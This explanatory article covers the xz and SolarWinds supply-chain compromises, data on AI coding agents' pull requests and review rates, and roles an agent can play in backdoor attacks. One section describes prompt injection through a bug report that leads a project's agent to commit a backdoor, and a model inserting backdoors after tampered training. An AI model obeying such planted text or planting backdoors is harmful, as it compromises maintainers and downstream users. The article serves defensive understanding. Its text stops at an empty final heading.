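# What the xz and SolarWinds compromises teach about AI agents that commit to shared code

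## What is a software supply chain, and where do coding agents enter it?

A software supply chain is everyone and everything that code passes through between its author and the machine that runs it. That includes the people who write and review the code, the site that stores it, the machines that turn it into an installable program and the services that hand the program out. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets through software they already trust. The attacker does not have to break into each computer, because the victims install the attacker's code themselves, often in a routine update. What the attacker plants is typically a backdoor, a hidden way into a system that someone put there on purpose. (A vulnerability is usually an accident.)

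Two attacks have shaped how people think about software supply chains. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders altered a vendor's product while the vendor was building it. In the xz attack, from 2024, an outsider spent more than two years earning the trust of the person who maintained a small compression library, then planted a backdoor in it. Both happened before coding agents were widely used. These are AI systems that read a codebase, run commands and make or propose changes over many steps. They now draft a large share of new code and often hold the passwords and keys that attackers want.

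### From a commit to a user's update

Suppose a volunteer notices that an open-source library, whose code anybody may read, gets leap years wrong. The volunteer copies the project's repository (its files and their history) to a laptop, edits one file and records the edit as a commit. The project now relies on the volunteer and on every program on that laptop. Almost nobody has checked any of this, and even the author's name on a commit is just text that the author's machine supplies. For that reason, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a draft from an industry project that sets supply-chain security standards, calls for the hosting site to record which logged-in account submitted the change.

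Next the volunteer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, who decides what enters the project and publishes its releases, can accept (merge) or refuse it. The project's tests run automatically on the proposed code, and ideally a second person reads it. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, a project can choose to block any pull request that fails its tests or lacks a set number of approvals, as GitHub's *Managing protected branches* explains.

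Open source relies heavily on code review, which is a weak defense. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected funds to themselves. A second reader could have caught it, but a single attacker may pose as several people, using false identities called sockpuppets, and approve their own work. SLSA also offers no direct fix for a malicious change that looks harmless, or for a reviewer who approves without reading.

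Once the maintainer merges the change, the project depends on the site that stores the code. Attackers broke into the server that stored the code for the PHP programming language and added two malicious commits without having to persuade a reviewer.

Most users never run source code directly. They install a release artifact, a file produced by a build system, which is the set of machines and scripts that turn source code into installable files. The build system fetches the merged code and any other packages it needs to produce the artifact. Provenance is a checkable record of who or what produced a piece of software, from which source and by which process. It lets users confirm that the file came from the official repository instead of taking the publisher's word for it. The attacker behind a malicious version of the browser extension The Great Suspender published software that did not match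 its supposed source.

SLSA separates source integrity (the stored code is what the project meant to accept) from build integrity (the file was faithfully built from that code). A project can have either without the other.

The publisher then signs the artifact with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key signed exactly this file, but not what happened to the file before then. Next, the publisher uploads the file to a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, which checks the uploader's credentials. But credentials can leak, and an attacker used leaked ones to replace a file that users of Codecov, a code-testing service, were downloading directly.

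Finally, a program on the user's machine detects a new version, downloads it, perhaps verifies its signature, and installs it. Hardly any users read the code, so users depend on everyone upstream. Delaying updates is a modest defence. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, report that one participant at a meeting with staff from six US government agencies described holding updates back for a day to several weeks, so that the vendor has time to fix a bad release first.

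### Why one small library matters so much

The leap-year fix will reach much more software than the volunteer might guess. Programmers rarely write date handling from scratch when they can reuse a package that somebody else maintains. A package that other software needs is called a dependency, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. A web framework uses the date library, a payroll product uses the framework, and the payroll company may not know the date library exists. If 40 packages use the library and 50 different products use each of those packages, the library is in 2,000 products after two steps. Real chains are often longer. Like the date library in this example, xz was included in many products through other packages.

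So every link in the path above is repeated for each dependency and for each of its own dependencies. SLSA cites event-stream, where an attacker who controlled an innocuous-looking dependency published a malicious version of it. The dependency's source code had no matching change, so someone reading the repository would have found nothing wrong.

Companies can keep track of the components inside a product with a list called a software bill of materials, but these lists are patchy. The officials Hamer and colleagues met complained that different tools produce different lists for the same software, that the lists often leave out the dependencies of dependencies, and that some vendors resist supplying them. A company that hears about a compromised library can therefore struggle to find out whether its own software uses that library.

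### Where agents act, and with whose permissions

An AI chatbot suggests code and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's model can reply with an action. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes a loop in which the model chooses a command, the surrounding software runs it on the user's machine, and the output goes back to the model, which picks the next step. An agent can compile a program, read the error, edit the code and try again without anyone stepping in. It can also install a missing package, so it may be choosing which strangers' code runs on the machine.

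Coding agents now work at most points along the supply chain. *Beyond code generation* (Liffen and Holleran, 2026) presents GitHub's Copilot as a tool for planning work, writing code, reviewing changes and investigating faults in running systems. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how a maintainer can assign Copilot an issue (a bug report or a request), and Copilot will write the fix and open the pull request. In some projects, an agent reads each new issue to label and sort it. Other agents comment on pull requests, and *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) already calls them "routine gatekeepers". Command-line agents can also run unattended inside the automated systems that test and build code.

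An agent's permissions depend on where it runs. On a personal laptop, it normally has the user's own permissions, so it can reach any passwords and keys the user can. The user could approve every command by hand, but Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually give in and allow everything. In an automated pipeline, the agent has whatever access the project gave the job it runs in, which might let it read a bug report or publish a release.

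On GitHub, Copilot and Devin act through their own bot accounts, whereas OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). In the second case, a maintainer sees the developer's name and track record, though the developer may have done little more than write a one-sentence prompt.

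SLSA calls for two people to review every change, including those made by bots, because someone who controls both a bot and a personal account could otherwise propose a change with one and approve it with the other. Even with no ill intent, a developer who launches an agent and then approves its pull request is in the same position, so only one person reviews the change.

Often not even that one review is on record. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 24.2% of a sample of 33,596 agent pull requests to popular projects, mostly from the first half of 2025, had at least one formal review. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of agent activity by the company Amplifying, covers a newer but much smaller sample of 268 agent pull requests that projects merged in August 2026, of which 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. The samples are too different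 to show a trend, but in both, most agent changes had no formal human review.

### How much code agents contribute

The largest figure comes from GitHub's annual review of its own platform. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in September were about six times March's count. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that GitHub's totals generally cover both private and public repositories.

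This is a share of proposals, so it doesn't mean that agents wrote 40% of the code or that maintainers accepted it. It is also a minimum, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. A rough calculation suggests the true share may be much higher. If September's share was only just above 40%, pull requests with no detected agent rose from about 90 million in March to about 160 million in September. It seems unlikely that people sped up that much unaided in six months. Other kinds of automation may explain part of the growth, but undetected agents are the most obvious explanation.

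Counts limited to public work are lower. Amplifying found a visible agent mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests in late November 2026, and nearly all of the marked ones came from Claude Code. The same index puts the October share at 30.1% across 32 programming languages, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Its commentary also calls Google's agent Jules a "quiet riser", though its table shows nine Jules pull requests in the latest week. The index therefore deserves less weight than GitHub's own count.

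The packages that everybody else builds on matter more to the supply chain than the average repository does. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) scanned 5,682 repositories behind the most-depended-on packages in sixteen registries and looked for commits that declare AI involvement. The share of such commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from people crediting an AI tool as a helper. Commits with an agent as the named author rose to 1.33% partway through the year but ended it at 0.41%, almost the same as at the start. Ten repositories account for 40.8% of all commits declaring AI involvement, and most active repositories have none.

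Five percent is well below 40%, but Nesbitt counted only what people chose to declare, so AI may have written some of the other 95% too. Instruction files for coding agents appear in 125 of the repositories that had no declared AI commits in the year. The scan also stops in July, before GitHub's September peak.

Coding agents are more common in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of agents in about 72% of projects created after August 2025, against 26% of older ones. A trace can be as little as one configuration file, so these figures measure how many projects use agents at all, not how much they use them. Some of these new projects will become dependencies of other software, and agent use may well increase in critical packages too.

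*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) gives the best explanation of why the counts disagree so much. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: a bot account, a signature in the commit message, a tag on the author's name and a configuration file. In data running to late 2025 they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, and a search for its bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. It matters just as much whether a study counts pull requests or commits. A census of pull requests misses 79% of the projects in which they found Claude Code commits, while a census of commits misses almost every project that uses Codex. Some agents leave no trace, because their work is committed under the developer's own name.

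Much of the academic research has the same problem because it relies on *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents across 116,211 repositories. The dataset is valuable, but findings from it are mostly about Codex in mid-2025. Collection ended that summer, and in the curated subset of popular projects, about 65% of the pull requests come from Codex and just over 1% from Claude Code, which now leaves more public marks than any other agent.

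### Victim, vector and detector

An agent can be a victim, a vector, or a detector in a backdoor attack. It is a victim when an outsider turns it against its own user. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it so that the system obeys it as an instruction. An agent is a vector when malicious code enters a project through it, and a detector when it finds such code.

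The first two roles, victim and vector, overlap. Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a bug report, and a project's agent reads the report and commits the outsider's backdoor. The agent is a victim because the outsider hijacked it, and also a vector because the backdoor came in through its commit. A tally by role would count this event twice.

The cases below are sorted by where the malicious aim began, because that makes the categories clearer. The aim may begin with an outsider who hijacks someone else's agent, as in the bug-report example. It may begin with an attacking agent or its operator, who goes after other people's projects. Or it may begin in the model itself, which puts a backdoor into code that its own user asked for, perhaps because somebody tampered with its training. Vyskočil and colleagues draw a similar line between prompt injection and an agent that acts on bad intentions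 nobody gave it, and they separate both from mistakes. An agent that writes insecure code by mistake creates a vulnerability without any malicious aim. The commit may look the same in all these cases, so working out where the aim began usually takes evidence from outside the code, such as the text the agent had read or its operator's instructions.

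## How did the xz backdoor get in, and how was it found?

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008 and then maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. The format makes files about 30% smaller than the older gzip format does, so many projects adopted it, and developers also use it to compress the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The backdoor went into liblzma, a library in XZ Utils that other programs load to compress or decompress data.

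### Friendly patches and unfriendly emails

Someone using the name Jia Tan opened a GitHub account in January 2021 and, on 29 October that year, sent the xz mailing list a first patch, which added a settings file for text editors. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) sees nothing wrong, even in retrospect, with that patch or the ones that soon followed. The second patch, in November, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which let outsiders check that a published file matches its source code.

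In February 2022 Collin merged the first commit from Jia Tan's address. In late April an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had accepted four others by then. On 19 May a second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited, that Jia Tan had been helping him privately, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

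Then the emails got nastier. On 7 June Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would happen until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues. He added that xz was an unpaid hobby project. A week later Kumar told him "you choke your repo". On 21 June Ens sympathized with Collin over his health, then used it as a reason for him to hand over part of the work. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

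Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, though the evidence is circumstantial. Cox reports that the journalist Brian Krebs found many of the email addresses in the case nowhere else online, even in leaked data. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published by the security company Kaspersky on Securelist, found similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the emails of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that the encryption keys for the Proton Mail accounts it examined dated from the day of the user's first post or a few days before, though the accounts may be older because users can replace their keys. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the accounts fit a known pattern of manipulation but that coincidence was still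 possible.

It's less clear how much the complaints mattered. Cox thinks they worked. But Collin had brought up a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, almost three weeks before Kumar called for a new maintainer, and the two also talked a lot in private. The complaints may only have sped up a decision that Jia Tan's unpaid work had already made attractive.

### From helper to release manager

Over the next few months Jia Tan began to speak for the project. In September 2022 Jia Tan told the mailing list what version 5.4.0 would contain. In November Collin named himself and Jia Tan as maintainers and directed bug reports to an address they shared. By 30 December Jia Tan could commit changes directly to the repository without anyone else's approval.

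Jia Tan then began to take over releases. For version 5.4.2, in March 2023, Jia Tan signed the version's label in the repository, but Collin built the archive, according to Collin's review notes on the website of Tukaani, the group of projects that includes xz. Cox mistakenly credits Jia Tan with that build. Jia Tan built and signed the archives for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin later checked these and found nothing malicious, so Jia Tan published several clean releases before the first bad one.

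Some of Jia Tan's other work in this period looks like preparation. In March 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests programs for bugs by feeding them malformed data, so that its reports on xz went to Jia Tan. In June a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed code that picks the fastest version of a function when a program starts, a feature the backdoor later relied on. In July Jia Tan switched the feature off in the copies of xz that OSS-Fuzz tests. Cox grants that Jansen's code and the July change could each be innocent on its own. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, which gave Jia Tan control of the page.

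### The bad releases and the push to spread them

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository, and the next day published version 5.6.0. Most people get xz through a distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, which packages Linux with thousands of other programs, so the attacker needed the distributions to adopt the new version. Debian added it to its unstable edition, which is mainly for developers and testers, on 26 February. A day later Jia Tan started emailing Richard Jones of Red Hat to get it into Fedora 40.

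On 29 February a developer proposed a change to another piece of software, systemd, that would apparently have cut the backdoor off from its target. The systemd project merged it on 5 March. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, has speculated that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried. Meanwhile, the backdoor had started causing Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, to report errors on Red Hat's distributions. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a change that supposedly fixed the errors. The next day Jia Tan replaced the hidden files, which actually fixed the errors, gave a harmless-sounding reason for the change and released version 5.6.1.

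On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to take 5.6.1, which contained an improved version of the backdoor. Securelist reprints emails in which other unknown accounts joined in within a day or so. One claimed that it was also getting the Valgrind errors, which the backdoor had caused, and that it needed the new version to continue its work. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, objected to such a large update coming from someone other than the package's named maintainer, and asked that maintainer whether he was still active. One of the new accounts replied that the maintainer hadn't uploaded anything in five years and that fixing the errors mattered more than a policy debate. Debian adopted 5.6.1 on 27 March, and the next day Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

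### Why review missed it

The attacker split the backdoor into parts that looked ordinary on their own. Most of it was in files that seemed to be test data. A compression library needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it handles bad input. The files are binary, so a reviewer who opens one sees gibberish. According to a note in the repository from long before Jia Tan arrived, developers had made many of the test files by hand, without any readable source, so nobody had a reason to look closely at a few more.

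The part that activated the hidden code was in the release archive but not in the repository. Many projects add automatically generated build files to their archives, so an extra file is normal. Jia Tan's archive included an altered copy of a common build script, which extracted the hidden code from the test files and put it into liblzma when a distribution built the package. The maintainer explains in *xz backdoor* (Collin, 2024) that the test files are harmless without this trigger. As in the event-stream attack, reading the repository would not have exposed a working backdoor. Signatures didn't help either, because Jia Tan was a maintainer and was entitled to sign both bad archives.

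Jia Tan also got sabotage past review in readable code. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan added a stray character to a build file, which disabled support for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably just missed the typo. The change had no direct role in the backdoor, and its purpose is still unclear.

### How a compression library reached the login service

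The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Linux distributions had connected OpenSSH to liblzma, which it doesn't use on its own, and the OpenSSH developers had nothing to do with xz.

On many Linux systems, systemd starts and tracks other services. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modified OpenSSH to tell systemd when it was ready, using a library called libsystemd. That library also handles jobs that involve compression, so it needs liblzma. As a result, OpenSSH's login service loaded both libraries into its own memory when it started. Code inside a running program can usually interfere with the rest of that program, whichever project wrote it. The backdoor used this to replace a function that OpenSSH calls while it checks a user's key.

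Some Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH, the program that controls who can log in to a machine, to add a convenience feature for reporting its status. That change caused OpenSSH to load a small library maintained by a volunteer. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS hadn't made the change, so the backdoor couldn't reach the login service on those systems.

According to Cox, the backdoor let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Only someone with the attacker's private key could use it. Nobody has seen the attacker send code through it, as Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* noted in 2024, so the attacker's plans for this access are unknown.

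### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, published his discovery on 29 March 2024 on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. His post, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), begins with odd symptoms he had noticed "over the last weeks" on machines running Debian's unstable edition. Remote logins were using a lot of processing power, and Valgrind was reporting errors.

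Freund timed a login attempt that was bound to fail. It took about 0.3 seconds with a clean liblzma and 0.8 seconds with the backdoored one. He then recorded the processor's activity with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged. The delay came from the backdoor searching the program's memory each time the program started. The backdoor had some defences against this kind of study. For instance, the slowdown did not appear at first when Freund started the login service by hand, and some debugging tools seemed to deactivate the backdoor.

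He initially assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz. Then he compared the official archive with the repository and found the altered build script only in the archive, which meant that the problem was in xz itself. He described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, and when he posted his findings he could say only that the code seemed likely to allow some form of unauthorised access.

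Freund reported the problem to Debian's security team and then to a private list for distributions, rather than to xz, because somebody inside the project appeared to be responsible. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, a day before the public announcement. On 29 March Red Hat announced that the backdoored version had shipped in Fedora's development edition and in the Fedora 40 beta. Debian also shut down and rebuilt the machines that build its packages, apparently in case the backdoor had spread to them.

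Freund's own post describes a slower investigation than later accounts tend to suggest, in which two seemingly unrelated symptoms turned out to have one cause. The Intercept reports that he noticed the problem on 29 March, and *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, opens with a routine benchmark on the same day.

### Who was behind it

Jia Tan's account committed the hidden files, and Jia Tan built and signed both bad archives. Freund thought it less likely that someone had hacked an honest developer than that Jia Tan was responsible, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on various lists. Jones (2024), whom Jia Tan had lobbied, wrote that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real names. Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind them, and Mastronardi argues that nobody may ever do so.

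Many people suspect a government. Fortune (2024) called the attack "probably a state-sponsored operation" a few weeks after the discovery, and Jonathan Corbet, a Linux journalist, thought that working on so many fronts at once suggested more than one attacker. The patience and skill fit a government, but they also fit a capable individual with a lot of free time, because much of the work was ordinary programming and a handful of emails. The administrator who spoke to The Intercept saw no indication either way.

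Securelist sets out three possibilities: a small team planned the attack over about three years, one person did so under several identities, or Jia Tan was an honest contributor whom a team manipulated in early 2024. Jia Tan made the malicious commits at unusual times of day, which gives the third possibility some support. Someone else may have been at the keyboard, or the usual person may have been in a rush. However, the third possibility doesn't easily explain Hans Jansen, who supplied code in June 2023 that the backdoor later used, disappeared for nine months, and came back to promote the backdoored release. Unless that was a remarkable coincidence, someone was preparing well before 2024.

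Even earlier, in 2021, Jia Tan's account changed another project, libarchive, to use a less secure function for printing text, and nobody objected at the time. The change might have been a test of whether anyone was paying attention, but inexperienced programmers make the same mistake innocently.

The guesses about Jia Tan's location are the weakest part of the public discussion. Each commit records a time zone. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits in the zone that covers China and 14 in zones two or three hours ahead of Greenwich. He theorized from those 14 that Jia Tan lived in China and worked for Israel. Hess (2024) replied the same day that Collin had handled many of the 14 himself. Finland is two hours ahead of Greenwich in winter and three in summer. Colomar soon admitted his mistake in a message that Bachmeyer (2024) quotes,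 saying that some of the recent dates seemed to come from Collin's commits, which Jia Tan had reapplied with the original times. Collin's own notes also give mundane explanations.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) found that the same history fit a working day in the eastern United States, except that the hours never shifted for daylight saving time. It also noted that anyone can change a commit's time before publishing it. The timestamps are weak evidence if the same set can point to China, Israel and the United States.

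### Aftermath

GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April 2024. By 30 March, Collin had posted a short first statement, which Solar Designer (2024) copied to the oss-security list to preserve it. He then reviewed Jia Tan's commits one at a time and published the finished review on 29 May, along with clean releases. He judged most of the commits to be fine. Removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight commits, and he chose to leave the history as it was. Collin also promised an article on how the backdoor got in and what others could learn from it, but his page still lists it as unfinished. He has kept working on xz, and Tukaani lists a March 2026 release of the Java version.

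Other projects had seen similar approaches. On 15 April 2024, two industry bodies, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, issued a joint warning, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024). OpenJS, which hosts JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders wanted it to update a popular project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities, and to make them maintainers although they had done little for the project. OpenJS refused. Its staff also spotted a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects hosted elsewhere and reported it to the US government's cybersecurity agency.

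These attempts may not be the work of the same people. They were much cruder than the xz attack, in which Jia Tan contributed useful code for about a year before getting direct access. But they suggest that xz wasn't the only project strangers tried to gain control of through persuasion.

*Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, reports that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor more than a year later. Docker Hub is a public store of "images", ready-made bundles of software that people copy and run. Other people had built new images on top of these 12, which brought the total to more than 35, and Binarly marked four of the derived images as the latest version on offer. The true number is probably higher, because Binarly checked only a small part of a store with nearly 12 million repositories, and looked only at images based on Debian.

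Binarly asked Debian to remove its images, but Debian declined because they were out of date, according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. The danger is fairly small, as Binarly concedes. An attacker would need the original private key, and the image would have to be running the login service where the attacker could reach it. Still, copies of a bad package can circulate for years even if a distribution withdraws it within a day.

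### The weaknesses behind it

The attacker found a project with one tired maintainer. Collin needed help, and Jia Tan's help was real, so it was reasonable to accept it. Debian was short of help too. Corbet notes that it had no active maintainer for its xz package and relied on occasional updates from people busy with other things. In their warning, OpenSSF and OpenJS recommend that a second developer review every change if possible, even a maintainer's. At xz, Collin alone would have had to review everything Jia Tan wrote.

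People also treated Jia Tan's reputation as proof of good intent. Collin's notes on the commits from December 2022 onwards are full of small complaints about style, occasional memory leaks and a few bugs that he had to fix. A normal contributor's record looks like this, but so does a patient attacker's until the attack. Jia Tan's two years of good work were decent evidence of skill, but an attacker had as much reason to do that work as an honest volunteer did.

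Nobody caught the difference between the release archive and the repository in time, although Collin had made a similar comparison for an earlier release. Before version 5.4.5 came out, he noticed that the file ownership and permissions recorded in Jia Tan's archive were wrong. The obvious explanation was that Jia Tan had run the wrong packaging command, but Jia Tan wouldn't admit it, even though that would have ended the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found no other problem and let the release go ahead. The same comparison would probably have exposed the altered build script in 5.6.0. The distributions could also have made it. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on 28 March, the day Freund made his private report.

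The discovery depended heavily on luck. The backdoor was slow and caused memory errors, and Freund, an engineer who noticed a half-second delay, was willing to spend weeks investigating it. Others had seen the Valgrind errors by early March, but Jia Tan had a fix ready and they trusted it. The administrator quoted by The Intercept is partly right to argue that Freund could catch the backdoor only because xz was open source, since he was able to compare the archive with the repository and see what didn't belong. But anyone could have made that comparison from 24 February onwards, and more than a month passed before anyone had a reason to.

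## How did attackers alter SolarWinds' software without changing its stored source code?

SolarWinds' main product, Orion, monitors customers' servers and network equipment. Intruders got into SolarWinds and put a program, now known as SUNSPOT, on a machine that built Orion. SUNSPOT added a backdoor called SUNBURST to new versions of Orion while the machine was building them. SolarWinds then signed these versions and sent them to customers as normal updates.

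### From the break-in to the update

Investigators have moved their estimate of when the break-in began back as they learned more. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019, and Krebs (2021) gave the day as 4 September. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, describes intruders with stolen login details who had access to the company's email and software development systems for at least nine months before October 2019. In August 2021, SolarWinds told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *Questions for the Record* (2021) that the first known access was in January 2019. It couldn't rule out an earlier date because it had no data going back that far.

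Nobody has established how the intruders got in. SolarWinds' investigators narrowed the possibilities to an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee into giving up login details. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, later sued the company, and its *Complaint* (2023) alleges that in January 2019 the intruders used the company's remote-access system from a device that SolarWinds did not manage. A network engineer had pointed out this gap in June 2018, and later explained that someone using it "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The two accounts are compatible, since the intruders could have guessed or stolen a password and then used it to log in remotely.

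The October 2019 release of Orion contained changes that the intruders apparently made only to test whether they could get code into a build. SolarWinds shipped it to customers, and nobody noticed. The real attack began on 20 February 2020, and the SUNBURST backdoor went out in three versions of Orion released between March and June. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. Customers already had the backdoor by then, so leaving the code there would mostly have increased the risk of discovery.

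### What SUNSPOT did during a build

The fullest public account is *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation. Building Orion involves running a compiler, which translates source code into a form that computers can run. The attackers' program, also called SUNSPOT, ran in the background on the build machine and kept checking whether a compiler was working on Orion. When it found one, it replaced one source file with a version that included SUNBURST, and the compiler processed that version along with the other files. After the build finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file.

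The attackers took great care not to break the build, because a failed build would have led SolarWinds' developers to look for the cause. For instance, SUNSPOT made the swap only if the original file was the version the attackers had planned for. CrowdStrike concludes that they understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote the tool, which fits the long time they spent inside the company.

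### Why review and signing both missed it

According to SolarWinds, the intruders never modified its source code repository, so a reviewer could have read all of Orion's stored code and found nothing wrong. On the build machine, the altered file was in place only while a build was running. In SLSA's terms, the attack compromised the integrity of the build but not of the source.

Code signing didn't expose the swap because SolarWinds signed the product afterwards. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became the company's chief executive in January 2021, after the attack came to light, told senators that code signing had "proven to be inadequate" (*Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, 2021).

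Senator Ron Wyden asked whether government security testing would have caught the backdoor, known as SUNBURST. SolarWinds replied that the three affected versions had never been tested, since an evaluation can take up to a year and only some versions get one. Earlier versions of Orion had passed certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme, but SolarWinds doubted that this would have found the backdoor because testing at that level isn't deep enough. Waiting a few weeks before installing updates, as some government staff now do, wouldn't have worked either, because the first compromised version came out in March 2020 and the public didn't learn about it until December.

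Comparing the product with its source code would have had a much better chance of detecting the change. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login details, and checks that the results agree, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. This is a strong defence against malware like SUNSPOT, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that is already in the repository, because all three builds would include it.

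### How many customers the intruders reached

Roughly 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of Orion. SolarWinds says the media mistook this for the number of customers hacked, which it estimates at fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran Orion on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the intruders. The intruders seem to have picked a small group from the rest.

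SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, and its estimate comes from a sample of internet address lookups. But *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021) also refers to dozens of organisations breached and thousands more left vulnerable. Mandia ran FireEye, the security company that found the backdoor. Most of the victims were government bodies and consulting, technology and telecoms companies in North America. Krebs reports that the intruders used SUNBURST to install another piece of malware on networks they wanted to explore more deeply, and that it was found at the US Treasury and the departments of Commerce, Energy and Justice.

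### Two customers who noticed something

*SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a Wired report that the Justice Department noticed in late May 2020 that one of its servers, which was running a trial version of Orion, was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) names the two customers who contacted SolarWinds that year as the US Trustee Program and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Trustee Program is the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, so Wired was almost certainly describing the incident that the program contacted SolarWinds about. SolarWinds, the department and two outside security companies investigated but did not find the cause.

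Palo Alto Networks contacted SolarWinds in the autumn about an incident that the SEC dates to October and SolarWinds dates to November. The SEC alleges that SolarWinds staff, including the head of security, Timothy Brown, saw its similarity to the May incident. When Palo Alto asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything like it before, an employee said no, then admitted to a colleague in a message that this was a lie.

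Only SolarWinds knew that both customers had seen a server behave strangely, and the same problem at two unrelated customers is a good reason to suspect the product. A truthful answer might have led Palo Alto to analyse Orion some weeks before FireEye did. It would not have helped the organisations that the intruders had already entered over the summer.

### How FireEye found the backdoor

In late November 2020, FireEye's security staff received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. People often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but the staff checked and found that the employee hadn't registered the phone and that someone else was using the account.

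More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation. On 8 December the company announced that hackers, probably working for a state, had stolen tools it used to test its customers' defences, but it still didn't know how they had got in. According to Mandia, the team had exhausted nearly every other lead when it examined a SolarWinds server and decided to reverse engineer the whole Orion product, working back from the finished program to what its code does. In Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020), a FireEye executive says the team went through 50,000 lines of code.

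The FBI phoned SolarWinds on 11 December to warn that it would later hear about an issue. FireEye told SolarWinds of its findings on 12 December and published them the next day. FireEye also found a feature that would shut down the SUNBURST backdoor, and activated it with help from Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy. This stopped the backdoor but didn't remove intruders who had already moved further into a victim's network.

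As with xz, the discovery began when someone outside the project followed up a small oddity. Andres Freund noticed a side effect of the xz backdoor itself, while FireEye noticed what the intruders did after using the SolarWinds one. FireEye found the backdoor in a closed product, which weakens the argument that people can find such backdoors only in open-source software. However, finding it took a large team of specialists, who started looking only because the intruders had stolen from FireEye.

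### Attribution to Russian intelligence

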